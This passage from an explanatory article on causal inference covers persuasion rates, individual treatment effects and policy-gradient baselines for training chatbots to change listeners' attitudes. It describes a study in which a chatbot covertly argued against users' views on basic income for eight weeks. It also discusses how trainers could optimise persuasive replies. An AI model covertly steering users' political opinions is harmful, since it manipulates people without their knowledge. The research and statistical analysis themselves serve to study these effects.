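$$\mathrm{SD}(\tau_i)=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}$$

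An experiment gives us σ₁ and σ₀. It doesn't give us *r*, because to calculate a correlation we would need both numbers for the same people. If both standard deviations are 30 points, the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0 when *r* is 1 and of 60 when *r* is −1. (A correlation of −1 also requires one distribution to be the mirror image of the other.)

A correlation of −1 would mean that the conversation turned the policy's strongest supporters into its strongest opponents, which is hard to believe. A correlation around 0.9 is more plausible, since people who would like the policy without the conversation would mostly still like it after the conversation. The standard deviation of individual effects is then 13.4 points. If those effects follow a bell curve with an average of 8, the conversation would move about 28% of people away from the policy. With a correlation of 0.99,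 the standard deviation would be 4.2 points and the share moved away would be about 3%. Both correlations seem reasonable, and we can't determine from the experiment which is closer to the truth.

Sometimes an experiment can at least show that effects differ between people. If everyone moved by the same amount, the spread of answers would be the same in both groups. If the standard deviation of answers were 36 after the conversation and 30 without it, individual effects would have a standard deviation of at least 6.

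Researchers can use people's starting attitudes to lower the largest possible standard deviation. They can measure how strongly those attitudes correlate with Y(0), using the control group, and with Y(1), using the people who had the conversation. If both correlations are 0.9, *r* must be at least 0.62, because two quantities that each correlate so strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. The largest possible standard deviation then falls from 60 to about 26, but the smallest is still 0.

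The number of people moved away from the policy is even harder to determine than the spread. In our population of six types, matching the lowest answers with the highest gives the widest spread of effects, but only two of the six effects are negative. A different pairing makes four of them negative, with losses of between 6 and 15 points, and gives the other two gains of 44 and 45, while the average is still 8. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) notes that the two extreme pairings give the sharp bounds when outcomes are yes-or-no, but not always when they are on a scale. By Kallus's formula for outcomes on a scale, if answers follow two bell curves with standard deviations of 30 and means 8 points apart, the share of people moved away could be anything from 0 to about 89%. At the upper end, most people would lose a little support and a few would gain a lot.

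### The persuasion rate

An average effect can be small simply because most of the audience already agreed, so economists often measure persuasion differently. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, studied the spread of Fox News, a conservative American television channel, to some towns and not others before the 2000 presidential election. They wanted to know what fraction of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican did so because of the channel. They called this fraction the *persuasion rate*.

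To calculate it, we divide the average effect by the share of people who received the message because of the campaign, and then by the share who would not have acted without it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. That sounds feeble. But if only 10% of the target group received the mailing and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is

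$$\frac{0.01}{0.10 \times 0.20} = 50\%$$

"Persuasion: Empirical Evidence" surveys field experiments, including one from the 1920s in which a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33% to 42%. Dividing those 9 points by the 67% who would not have registered without the card gives a persuasion rate of 13.4%.

The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as having received the message. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns with Fox News. From that gain, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated persuasion rates between 3% and 28%, depending on how they measured the channel's audience.

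In 2023, the economists Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee restated the persuasion rate in terms of potential outcomes. With 1 for acting as the message urges and 0 for not doing so, it is

$$\theta = P\{Y(1)=1 \mid Y(0)=0\}$$

The persuasion rate is the chance that a person acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it. In our example, 60% of people would not support the policy without the message, and the message persuades between 10% and 50% of all people. The persuasion rate is therefore between 10/60 and 50/60, or 16.7% and 83.3%.

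The usual formula gives 16.7%, which is correct only if the message drives nobody away, an assumption economists call *no backlash*. If the message does drive some people away, they cancel out some of those it wins over, so the average effect understates how many people it wins over. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, therefore treat the usual formula as a lower bound on the persuasion rate when backlash is possible.

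In our example, between 20% (10/50) and 100% (50/50) of the people who support the policy after receiving the message do so because of it. If all we know about Ana is that she received the message and now supports the policy, there is at least a 20% chance that she would not have supported it otherwise. That is about as much as we can learn about her in particular from the experiment.

### What if nobody is driven away?

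Televised debates show how much the no-backlash assumption can matter. Earlier research on 56 debates in seven countries found no discernible effect on how people voted. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed 42,136 survey responses from the three days before and after each debate. Their outcome was whether a person's intended vote matched their eventual vote, and undecided people counted as not matching. The persuasion rate here is therefore the share of voters whose stated intention would match their vote after a debate, among those whose intention wouldn't match without one.

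The debates weren't randomly assigned, so Jun and Lee needed two assumptions. The first was that, even without the debate, people who answered after it would have been at least as likely to state an intention matching their eventual vote as those who answered before it, because the election was closer. The second, no backlash, was that a debate never confuses a voter who would otherwise have named the candidate they went on to choose. Under these assumptions, they estimated that the average effect was at most 0.68 percentage points and the persuasion rate at most 3.37%. The persuasion rate is about five times larger because roughly 80% of people would have given a matching intention anyway. Allowing for sampling error, the limits rise to 1.6 points and 7.9%.

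Without the no-backlash assumption, the same figures would allow a persuasion rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. Debates might help many undecided voters make up their minds while confusing nearly as many others. Jun and Lee find this implausible, and the assumption is easier to accept because their outcome is whether a voter's stated choice matches the eventual vote. A voter whom a debate persuades to switch candidates doesn't violate the assumption, since the voter will state the new choice when asked after the debate, and that choice matches the eventual vote.

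The assumption is harder to defend when the outcome is support for a policy. A clumsy argument can put off someone who was mildly in favour, as the chatbot did with Ema. Coppock (2016) provides some indirect evidence for the assumption, finding no subgroup with a negative average effect in 20 persuasion experiments. But a subgroup's average effect can be zero or positive even when some people in it are driven away.

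### Should decisions depend on individual effects?

If no one can observe the hidden pairing, perhaps it shouldn't affect anyone's decisions. Statisticians have argued about this mostly in medicine, where driving someone away corresponds to a treatment killing a patient who would have lived without it.

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They argue that the difference should matter to a patient considering the drug for temporary pain relief. They also argue that researchers can sometimes distinguish the two possibilities by adding data on people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug.

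The main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of men survived with the drug and 21% survived without it. The results for women were virtually the same. In a survey of people who were free to choose, 70% of men took the drug, and the survival rate was 70% both for men who took it and for men who didn't. So 49% of all men both took the drug and survived. Since the trial showed that only 49% would survive if every man took it, none of the men who chose to avoid it would have survived with it. But 70% of those men survived without it, and these survivors made up 21% of all men. The drug would therefore have killed 21% of men. The same reasoning shows that it would have saved 49%.

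The survey results were different for women, with 27% of those who took the drug surviving, compared with 70% of those who avoided it. Combining these results with the trial shows that the drug would save 28% of women and kill none. This difference between men and women could not have been found from the trial alone. People's choices about whether to take a drug can be informative because people may know things about themselves that the researchers never recorded.

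We can apply the same method to our message. Suppose a website offers it to visitors and half of them read it. Support for the policy is 70% among readers and 50% among those who skip it, so supporters who read it make up 35% of all visitors and supporters who skip it make up 25%. In the experiment, 50% of people supported the policy when everyone received the message. Readers account for 35 points of that, so people who would normally skip the message must account for the other 15. That is 10 points fewer than when they skip it, so the message must drive away at least 10% of all people. It could drive away as many as 40%, so the data on people's choices rule out the most favourable population in the table but not the least favourable. Other website data might reveal even less. If 60% of readers and 30% of skippers supported the policy, the share driven away could be anything from 0 to 35%.

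Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". One of their objections is that it requires the trial and the survey to cover the same kind of people, which they rarely do. They cite a large arthritis study in which patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in two nearly identical parts of the study. In our example, the website's visitors might have liked the policy more to begin with than the people in the experiment did. If 50% of the people in the experiment would have supported the policy under free choice, instead of the 60% on the website, there would no longer be any evidence that the message drives people away. The method also assumes that people respond to a message they seek out just as they would if a researcher had shown it to them, which is a strong assumption for persuasion.

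Dawid and Senn's central argument would hold even if we knew exactly what share of men the drug saves and what share it kills. Suppose a doctor, anxious to do no harm, gives men the drug only if it saves more than three times as many as it kills. It saves 49% and kills 21%, so the doctor withholds it, and 21% of the men survive instead of 49%. They find it hard to see how that could be ethical. If the doctor can't tell in advance which men the drug would kill, giving it to all of them saves the most lives.

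By the same argument, I think a campaign that wants as many supporters as possible should send the message, because it raises support from 40% to 50% in all three populations in the table.

The message changes the answers of 10% of people in one population and 90% in another, so anyone who cares about more than the total may still want to know which one is real.

The shares also matter for deciding what to study next. Mueller and Pearl point out that if doctors found a marker for the men the drug would kill, they could withhold the drug from those men, and 70% of men would survive instead of 49%. Likewise, a campaign that could identify everyone its message would drive away could raise support to as much as 90%, but to no more than 50% if the message drives nobody away. Dawid and Senn would reply that once such a marker exists, the average effect among people with the marker is enough to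 guide the decision.

In practice, the two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that both approaches always give the same answer about whether the data show harm. In the website example, we inferred that the message drives people away because it lowers support among those who would skip it, from 25% of everyone to 15%, which is an ordinary negative average effect. Either side could recommend letting people skip the message, which gives 60% support.

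The remaining disagreement is about values. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that it is coherent to treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent one. But when a rule scores each person on both potential outcomes, an experiment can identify the average score only if the score is the sum of one part that depends only on Y(1) and another that depends only on Y(0). Counting +1 for each person won over and −1 for each person driven away meets this condition, and the average is the 10-point effect. If each person driven away counts −2 instead, the condition fails and the average could be anything from +0.10 to −0.30. A training reward based on that score would be just as uncertain.

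A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Watson and Beckers (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that a cautious doctor only needs to know whether the share of patients harmed is below some limit. In our example, even if the message drives away the full 40%, sending it is justified for anyone who thinks driving one person away is less than 1.25 times as bad as winning one over is good. Knowing which way people leaned beforehand cut the maximum driven away to 12.5%, which raises that figure to 1.8. Someone who thinks driving a person away is three times as bad would need to know that the message drives away less than 5%.

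The meaning of "driven away" is also less clear if people's answers depend partly on chance. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of supporting the policy without the message and a 50% chance with it, and the two outcomes are independent. Then 20% of people would support it only without the message, as in the table's intermediate case, although the message raised everyone's chance of supporting it. Watson and Beckers therefore suggest that a doctor who allows for chance could tolerate a larger share of apparent harm. Dawid and Senn doubt that a person has two definite potential outcomes at all, unless the world is fully deterministic. The average effect is 10 points whether or not people have such definite outcomes.

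## Can reinforcement learning work without individual effects?

A listener's final attitude is a poor measure of how much one conversation persuaded them, as Chloe's 74 and Farid's 38 showed, but it works well as a training reward over many conversations. The chatbot doesn't choose whether it talks to Chloe or Farid, so the attitudes they would have had anyway can't favour one reply over another on average.

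### Why Y(0) drops out

A chatbot has many possible replies, so we need a potential outcome for each. Yᵢ(*a*) is the attitude person *i* would report after reply *a*, and Yᵢ(0) is still the attitude without any persuasion. The individual effect of reply *a* is Yᵢ(*a*) − Yᵢ(0). For simplicity, we assume the chatbot writes only one reply.

Policy gradient methods multiply the reward by ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), the change to the model's settings that would make the chosen reply more likely. By the chain rule, this equals ∇π(*a* | *s*) divided by π(*a* | *s*). When we average it over all possible replies, weighting each by its probability, the division cancels:

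$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so any change that makes some replies more likely makes others less likely by the same total.

Now consider one person. Yᵢ(0) is the same number whichever reply the model draws, so we can take it outside the sum, where it multiplies zero. Subtracting it from the reward therefore changes nothing on average:

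$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_i(a)-Y_i(0))\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The left side is the average adjustment from training on the unobservable individual effect. The right side is the average adjustment from training on the final attitude, which anybody can record. The two sides are equal for each person, so they are equal for any group of people. In effect, Y(0) is a valid baseline, even though nobody can record its value. *KL for a KL* (2026) gives the same derivation for baselines in general.

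Suppose the model chooses between replies A and B with equal probability, and a single setting makes A more likely and B less likely. The gradient is then +½ for A and −½ for B. Chloe would report 74 after A, 72 after B and 70 after neither, so the individual effects are 4 for A and 2 for B. Training on her final attitude moves the setting by +37 if the model draws A and −36 if it draws B, an average of +0.5. Training on the individual effects moves it by +2 or −1, which also averages +0.5. Both methods make A more likely at the same average rate, but training on final attitudes makes much larger adjustments in opposite directions, which nearly cancel on average.

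A chatbot may also tailor its replies, for instance by giving A mostly to people who already like the policy. Listeners who get A will then have a higher average Y(0) than those who get B. This is harmless because the condition on baselines applies separately to each prompt. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), a baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt if it is independent of the reply once the prompt is fixed. Y(0) meets this condition because the model draws its reply using only the prompt and a random number. Among people with the same prompt, this draw assigns replies at random, as in a randomised experiment.

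The result also holds for longer conversations. The log-probability of everything the chatbot writes is the sum of one term per reply, and each term's gradient averages to zero given the conversation so far. Yᵢ(0) is the same whatever the chatbot writes next, so it adds nothing to the expected gradient for any reply.

It even makes the before-and-after difference a reasonable reward, although we could learn little about Ben from that difference. His starting attitude, his first slip with the slider and the letter from his landlord are the same whichever reply he gets, so none of them biases training. His courtesy might bias it, because it can depend on the reply. If he adds 3 points to his answer out of politeness after a warm reply and none after a dry one, training will favour warmth whether or not it persuades anyone.

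### Ranking replies without a control group

Suppose final attitudes average 52 after reply A and 50 after reply B. Reply A is better by 2 points, whatever people would have thought without the conversation. If they would have averaged 46, the replies raise attitudes by 6 and 4 points. If they would have averaged 55, the replies lower attitudes by 3 and 5 points, and training will still make A more likely because it lowers them less. A trainer needs a control group to tell these cases apart and to decide whether the chatbot should bring up the subject.

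A trainer can even rank policies that nobody has used yet. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019), in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, did this with records of which advertisement design each user saw and whether the user clicked. If the old policy chose design *a* for a user with characteristics *x* with probability *p*(*a* | *x*), the average reward under a new policy π is

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)}\right]$$

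The weights give more influence to outcomes from designs that the new policy would choose more often. The formula uses only the outcome of the design each user saw. Using data from the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, Narita and colleagues predicted that choosing the best design for each kind of user would raise the click rate by 10 to 15 percent. The method works only if the old policy had some chance of showing every design to every kind of user, since a design that nobody saw has no outcomes to reweight.

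### How many people does it take?

The missing comparison makes training noisier. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each person gets reply A or reply B, and A is better by 2 points. Attitudes have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30. We can estimate the difference from one person's attitude, Y, as +2Y if the person got A and −2Y if the person got B. Powers, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *Some methods for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation in high-dimensions*, call this the *transformed outcome*. The doubling makes up for each reply going to only half of the people, so the estimate averages exactly 2 points. Each adjustment to the setting in the two-reply policy above is a quarter of this estimate, so it is equally noisy relative to its average.

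Single estimates are wildly wrong. Somebody who reports 50 contributes either +100 or −100. The standard deviation of one person's estimate is

$$\sqrt{4\,(50^2+30^2)}\approx 117$$

Subtracting 50 from every attitude before doubling removes the 50² and leaves a standard deviation of 60. The trainer can reduce this further by predicting each person's final attitude from their starting attitude and subtracting that prediction instead of 50. If starting attitudes explain 80% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 13.4 points, and doubling makes it about 27. The "people needed" column shows how many people it takes for the true difference to be twice its standard error. The last column is calculated assuming attitudes follow a bell curve around the number subtracted.

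| Subtracted from the final attitude | Standard deviation of one estimate | People needed | Chance that one person's estimate favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 117 | 13,600 | 50% |
| The mean, 50 | 60 | 3,600 | 51.3% |
| A prediction from the starting attitude | 27 | 720 | 53.0% |

With no baseline, the estimate from one person always favours whichever reply that person got, because attitudes on this scale are never negative. Even with the best baseline in the table, a single conversation is only slightly more informative than a coin flip. But the average over 720 conversations has about a 98% chance of favouring the better reply.

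Much of the noise in the first row comes from the coin landing unevenly. Powers and colleagues show that the estimate without a baseline differs from the ordinary difference between the two groups' means by

$$\frac{N_A-N_B}{n}\,(\bar Y_A+\bar Y_B)$$

where N is the number of people who got each reply. If 52 people out of 100 get A, that is an error of about 4 points, twice the true difference. Subtracting the mean removes nearly all of this error.

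A trainer could also subtract the starting attitude instead of a prediction based on it. If the spread of attitudes doesn't change and the trainer also subtracts the average gain, this takes about 760 people in our example. But subtracting the starting attitude adds noise if its correlation with the final attitude is below 0.5.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on language models that act over many steps, explains that, under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of an adjustment is the average squared size of the gradient multiplied by the variance of the reward after subtracting the baseline. A better baseline lowers the variance of the adjustment by reducing the second factor. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the best baseline as the expected reward for the prompt under the current policy.

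By that standard, Y(0) would not be an ideal baseline even if we knew it. Suppose reply A moves everyone by 6 points and reply B moves everyone by 4. A trainer who subtracted each person's true Y(0) would estimate the 2-point difference as +12 from a person shown A and −8 from a person shown B. These estimates have a standard deviation of 10, so the trainer would need 100 people. Subtracting Y(0) + 5 would give exactly +2 every time, so one person would be enough. The most useful baseline is therefore what each person would report after a typical reply.

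### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Halving the size of the difference also quadruples the number of people needed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured a very small effect and a large one in the same experiment. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and after people had used it for about four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

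The covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (standard error 1.4), and the one open conversation moved it by 21 points (standard error 2.1). At the same precision per person, a study would need about 19,000 people for the covert effect to be twice its standard error, and 54 for the open one.

On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.018. The effect was nearly twice its standard error, close to the ratio in our table, and reaching that precision took 2,566 people. The coin-flip example requires a similar number. With a standard deviation of 30, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about 1 point, half the difference in the table, so reaching the table's ratio would take nearly four times 720 people. The similarity makes sense because Velez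 and colleagues also adjusted for earlier attitudes. Their standard error suggests that this adjustment removed at least roughly three-quarters of the variance.

A trainer has a harder task than the researchers did, because training compares one persuasive approach with another. The open conversation's effect was 0.36 standard deviations. If two openly persuasive approaches differed by a fifth of that, about 600 people would be enough to find the better one, given baselines as good as the best one in the table. If two covert approaches differed by a fifth of the covert effect, it would take about 70,000 people, each using the chatbot for eight weeks.

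Credit assignment would also be harder. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. On average, only about two of these mentioned basic income, and four in ten people never encountered it. If each person's final attitude were the reward for everything the chatbot wrote to them, nearly all the reinforced replies would have nothing to do with basic income.

### The advantage as a causal effect

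Reinforcement learning researchers call the expected reward after an action, minus the expected reward in that situation, the *advantage* of the action:

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s]$$

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) interprets the advantage as the causal effect of an action compared with what the policy would normally do. If final attitudes average 52 after reply A and 50 after reply B, and the policy chooses between them by coin flip, the overall average is 51, so the advantage is +1 for A and −1 for B. B's advantage is negative even if B raises attitudes by 4 points compared with no persuasion. The advantage is also an average over everyone in the same situation, so it doesn't show what either reply did to Ana.

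Pan and colleagues limit this interpretation to settings where the agent observes everything relevant, so that no hidden factor affects both the action and the reward. A chatbot can't see a listener's thoughts, but those thoughts can influence its choice of reply only through what the listener types. The interpretation therefore still holds if the situation includes the whole transcript. It can fail if a chatbot learns from transcripts of human canvassers' conversations. A canvasser who sees a listener nodding may use a bolder argument, and the trainer, who can't see the nod, would credit that argument with persuading someone who was already changing their mind.

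In practice, the first average in the formula is unknown, so training uses one person's outcome in its place. Ana's 62 minus the policy's usual 51 gives +11, most of which may reflect how Ana differs from other people. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) attributes the high variance of the usual estimate to this mismatch between one individual's outcome and a population average. To remove the mismatch, we would have to compare Ana with herself, which would require knowing her individual effect.

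### Can later information help?

Mesnard and colleagues propose judging an action using information that becomes available only afterward. In their example, Alice plays football with strangers and plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and wins them the game. Alice had no reason to expect better than an even chance of winning, so ordinary training would treat the win as a success and reinforce her mistakes. After seeing Megan play, Alice can tell that they were likely to win anyway, so she should take little credit. This correction is fair because Alice's playing had no effect on Megan's skill.

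They call a baseline that uses later information a *hindsight baseline*. They prove that it introduces no bias if that information is independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. Under that condition, the variance of the advantage estimate can only stay the same or fall.

One of their experiments rewarded an agent for choosing a number close to a target, with random noise added to the reward. The agent then received feedback that mixed together the target, its choice and the noise. Ordinary policy gradient training performed much worse as the noise grew. Training with a hindsight baseline that was trained to carry no information about the agent's choice was hardly affected. Weakening that restriction sharply reduced performance, because the baseline absorbed the effect of the agent's own choices, which was then counted as luck. Even with the full restriction, a little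 information about the choice leaked through, and the method did worse when there was very little noise to remove.

In a persuasion study, the baseline could include newly published rent figures, because they come out whatever the chatbot writes, but not a listener's concession halfway through the conversation, because the chatbot's reply can affect it. Suppose 60% of people concede a point after reply A and 50% do after reply B. Those who concede end with an average attitude of 60, and those who don't end with an average of 40. The average final attitude is therefore 52 after A and 50 after B. If the baseline is 60 for people who conceded and 40 for everyone else, the reward minus the baseline averages zero after both replies. Reply A is better because it wins more concessions, but the baseline has subtracted exactly that benefit, and more data would not restore it. *Your Language Model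 is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that breaks the rule can lead training to a worse policy.

A baseline can also use a wrong guess about someone's individual effect without biasing training. Suppose the trainer knows how attitudes are distributed with and without the conversation, and assumes that everyone would have the same rank in both distributions. Ema reports 54 after the conversation, the third lowest of the six possible answers, so the trainer guesses that she would have reported 45 without it, the third lowest answer in that distribution. She would actually have reported 60, her true Y(0). The trainer would therefore estimate that the chatbot moved her 9 points towards the policy, when it moved her 6 points away.

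But if the trainer ranks people separately for each reply, the guessed values of Y(0) have the same distribution whichever reply people got, so errors like Ema's cancel in the average. Mesnard and colleagues argue more generally that all accounts of individual effects that fit the data have the same average effects, and so lead to the same best policy. They suggest choosing the account that gives the least noise, even if it gets individuals wrong.

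### Replies that change who answers

The proof assumes that the trainer measures everyone's final attitude. If a reply affects who stays until the last question, training can go wrong no matter how many people take part.

Suppose half of the listeners are at 70 and half are at 30, and neither reply changes anybody's attitude. Everyone stays after reply B, so the average is 50. Reply A is so blunt that half of the people at 30 leave before the final question. The average among those who remain is 56.7, so A appears better by 6.7 points. Y(0) no longer cancels out of the comparison, because its average among the people who answer depends on the reply. Assigning a reward of zero when someone leaves doesn't solve the problem, because A's average would then be 42.5, making A appear worse than B.

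Subtracting each person's starting attitude would fix the problem here, since everyone who answers shows a change of zero. But suppose the people who left had first moved 10 points away from the policy because the reply annoyed them. Everyone who stayed would still show no change, and the trainer would have no record of the harm.

The best remedy is to measure people even if they stop talking to the chatbot. Velez and colleagues paid $10 for the final survey, and 81% of each group answered it. Different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each group, so the researchers compared the respondents on 20 characteristics measured earlier and found no sign of a difference. But the covert persuasion made people less willing to keep using the chatbot, so a company that measured only returning users' attitudes could easily mistake driving opponents away for persuading them.

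### Listeners who influence one another

Training can also go wrong when one listener's conversation affects another's answer. Suppose the trainer uses Ben's final attitude as the baseline for Ana's. Without any persuasion, she would report 50 and he would report 30. Reply A raises Ana to 60, and she repeats it to Ben, which raises him to 36. Reply B raises Ana to 55, but she doesn't repeat it, so Ben stays at 30. Ana's reward minus the baseline is 24 after A and 25 after B, so training favours B, even though A raised both their attitudes more. Ben's attitude would have been a valid baseline if he and Ana had never met.

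A fixed baseline would correctly rank the replies by their effect on Ana, but it would leave out the 6 points that Ben gained. A trainer who cares about both could treat the whole office as one participant and use its average attitude as the reward. This leaves fewer participants, and each one's reward depends on many conversations.

If Ben's chatbot draws its replies independently of Ana's, whatever he tells her at lunch only adds noise to her reward. But training then measures the effect of changing her conversation while everyone else's chatbot stays the same. An argument that works well on one person might work less well once the whole office has heard it.

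### Rewards that no amount of data can rank

Some rewards are impossible to learn from even if everyone answers and nobody talks to anyone else. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, give a precise test. Write *y* for the complete list of a person's potential outcomes, and *y*ₖ for the outcome under option *k*. They prove that data from a randomised experiment identify the difference in average reward between any two policies if and only if the reward for choosing *a* has the form

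$$r(a;\,y)=c(y)+\sum_k w_k(a,\,y_k)$$

The first part, *c*, can combine a person's potential outcomes in any way, but it can't depend on the option chosen. Each of the other parts can depend on the option chosen, but it can use only one potential outcome. The individual effect, Y(*a*) − Y(0), passes the test. We can't identify its value for Ana from any data, but we can still use data to learn which policy makes it larger on average.

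Some rewards pass the test but require a control group. Suppose a trainer penalizes the chatbot for starting a conversation with someone who would have supported the policy anyway. The penalty depends on Y(0) and on whether the chatbot started a conversation, so the trainer can use a control group to estimate how often it would apply. Koch and Imai discuss a similar case where a judge can release a defendant, require supervision or order detention. A penalty for being stricter than necessary passes their test because it adds up separate terms for what would have happened under each milder option.

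Paying the chatbot for each mind it changes fails the test. With 1 for supporting the policy and 0 for not supporting it, the payment for one person is

$$Y(a)\,(1-Y(0))=Y(a)-Y(a)\,Y(0)$$

The product at the end equals 1 for people who would support the policy with or without the reply. Their number can vary from reply to reply, and no experiment can count them.

Suppose support is 40% with no message, 50% with reply A and 55% with reply B. If neither reply drives anyone away, A wins over 10 people in 100 and B wins over 15, so B gets a higher reward. But A might instead win over 50 and drive 40 away, while B's effects stay the same. A would then get a much higher reward. The data would be identical in both cases, so even a million conversations couldn't show which reply should get the higher reward under this scheme.

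The same product explains why experiments can identify the average score if each person driven away counts −1, but not if each counts −2. With a penalty of *k*, the reward becomes

$$Y(a)-k\,Y(0)+(k-1)\,Y(a)\,Y(0)$$

The product disappears only if *k* is 1, and then we are training on the individual effect again. Several other rewards that might seem reasonable also fail the test.

| Reward for one conversation | Can unlimited data rank replies by it? |
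|---|---|
| Final attitude | Yes |
| Individual effect | Yes |
| 1 if the final attitude is above 50 | Yes |
| 1 if the reply wins the person over, −1 if it drives them away | Yes |
| 1 if the reply wins the person over, −2 if it drives them away | No |
| 1 if the individual effect is at least 10 points | No |
| The size of the individual effect, in either direction | No |

A trainer could replace Y(0) with the person's starting answer and reward the model for everyone who says no before the conversation and yes afterwards. This reward is learnable because the starting answer is the same whichever reply the model gives. But it matches a reward for changing minds only if people would otherwise have kept their starting answers. It also ignores people who move from yes to no, so a reply that moves 20 people to yes and 20 others to no would get the same reward as one that moves 20 people to yes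 and none to no.

The no-backlash assumption would also solve the problem. Under it, everyone who would support the policy without a reply would also support it with one, so Y(*a*)Y(0) equals Y(0) and the reward for changed minds becomes Y(*a*) − Y(0). Koch and Imai show that, with yes-or-no outcomes, an assumption of this kind makes every such reward learnable.

Without that assumption, one option is to prepare for the worst case. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, consider a doctor deciding which patients to treat. Let *g* be the value of saving a patient, *l* the cost of killing one and *c* the cost of treatment. For patients with characteristics *x*, treatment is worth

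$$g\,\tau(x)+(g-l)\,h(x)-c$$

where τ(*x*) is their average effect and *h*(*x*) is the share of them whom treatment would kill. If killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, the unknown share *h*(*x*) matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the smallest possible loss compared with some reference policy, such as treating everyone, treating no one or choosing with perfect knowledge. They applied this to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and found that the recommendations varied substantially depending on the reference policy and on how much worse they considered it to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

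## How do reward models turn many people's outcomes into a score for one reply?

Even with the best baseline in our example, one listener's final attitude favours the better of two replies only 53% of the time, and comparing them reliably takes about 720 listeners. A trainer can't recruit 720 people for every pair of replies, because a chatbot writes most of its replies once, to one person. A reward model instead learns from many different conversations to predict the outcome of a new reply.

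### A score is an average over people

Suppose Ana, Chloe and Farid had conversations so alike that a reward model can't tell them apart, and they reported 62, 74 and 38. If training aims to make the reward model's squared errors small, the best single prediction for all three is their mean, 58. With unlimited data, the score for reply *a* in situation *s* becomes

$$r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]$$

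The situation includes the transcript so far and anything else the reward model receives about the listener, such as a starting attitude. A score of 58 is therefore the average final attitude of people in the same situation. It includes whatever attitude they would have had without the chatbot, and nobody can tell from it that the chatbot moved Farid 17 points and Chloe only 4.

Policy gradient training can do without that information. The term ∇ log π depends only on the situation and the reply, so replacing each person's outcome with the average for that situation and reply leaves the expected adjustment unchanged:

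$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

A reward model also removes most of the noise. If final attitudes average 52 after reply A and 50 after reply B, an exact reward model always scores A at 52 and B at 50, so one score for each reply is enough to compare them. Data from hundreds of listeners is still needed earlier, when the reward model learns the averages. A real reward model will get some averages wrong, and it will keep repeating those mistakes as a trainer uses it to score more replies.

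### Learning about listeners instead of replies

A reward model can predict outcomes well and still be useless for choosing replies. The table shows two invented reward models and two kinds of listener.

| Listeners | Reply | True average | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards the policy | A | 72 | 71 | 62 |
| Lean towards the policy | B | 70 | 71 | 60 |
| Lean against the policy | A | 32 | 31 | 42 |
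| Lean against the policy | B | 30 | 31 | 40 |

Reward model 1 is never off by more than a point, but its scores depend only on who likes the policy, so it gives replies A and B the same score. Reward model 2 is off by 10 points every time, but it always correctly scores A 2 points above B.

The first reward model would score higher on the usual test, which is to predict outcomes that weren't in its training data. In our coin-flip example, attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 and starting attitudes explain 80% of the variance. Knowing which reply each person got would raise that to about 80.1%. So a trainer who sees a reward model explain 80% of the variance has learned almost nothing about whether it can rank replies.

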